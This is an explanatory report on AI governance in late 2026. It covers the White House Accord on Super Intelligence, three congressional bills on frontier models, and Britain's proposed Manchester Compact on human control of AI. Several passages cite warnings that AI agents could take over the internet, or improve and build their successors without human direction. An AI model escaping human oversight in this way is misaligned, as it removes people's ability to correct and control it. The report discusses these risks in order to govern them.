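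### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

President Trump rejected the proposals on 14 September. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", argued that only China would gain from a slowdown, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His suggestion that regulation could bankrupt the leading companies is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that their executives were asking for protection from competition.

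On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Each promised four layers of checks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- internal controls on what models can do and how well aligned they are
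- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei called it "a start".

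The accord covers part of Amodei's first step but leaves out the slowdown, since none of the four layers limits how fast a company improves its models. In December, the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord gives the government no way to punish a company that misses these deadlines. Officials do have other means of pressure, and in June they used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

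### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier models that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
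|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Review, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests against government standards, even before a company uses a model internally |
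| Direct limit on pace | No | No | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act reflects what companies and safety researchers can most easily agree on. The version introduced in July would have required developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, as saying that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The draft behind the bill would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that unions and consumer groups quickly criticised the override. The revised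 bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, has not formally joined it.

The MONITOR Act is closest to the priorities of officials who want a say over each new model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. That could also make the government's criteria public.

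The SAFE AI Act would do the most for people who want a slowdown. The regulator could limit the growth of a model's capabilities or of the inputs used to build it, such as computing power. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would address Amodei's fear of AI that builds its successors. The government evaluators would also have the legal force that Karpf says volunteers lack.

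The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, something AI ethics researchers have wanted for years. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation from one in OpenAI's. A job applicant rejected by a biased model might find it harder to show that the rejection was an unintended action. The other provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe concern dangerous models, not discrimination or working conditions. An earlier proposal by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin seems better suited to those complaints. It would treat AI systems as products so that people could sue over the harm they cause.

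Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and they clearly want Congress to act. They say its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Amodei warned that agents could take over the internet sometime between March and September 2027. The power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once, but a minister or official needs good evidence to use it, and the evaluators who might supply that evidence would not be in place until later.

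None of the three is law. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but supporters of a bill would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto by Trump.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Like Amodei, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

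The proposed compact resembles Amodei's third step because the G20 includes both the United States and China. It doesn't set an explicit limit on pace, though a strict rule on human oversight could restrict AI research that runs without people, as the SAFE AI Act might. Independent checks and disclosure would also serve AI ethics researchers if negotiators chose to cover discrimination as well as hacking.

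Burnham will need the agreement of the American government, whose delegation said in February that it totally rejected global governance of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, from Business Quarter (December 2026), reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. If the talks stall, this approach could delay the law that two parliamentary committees have asked for.
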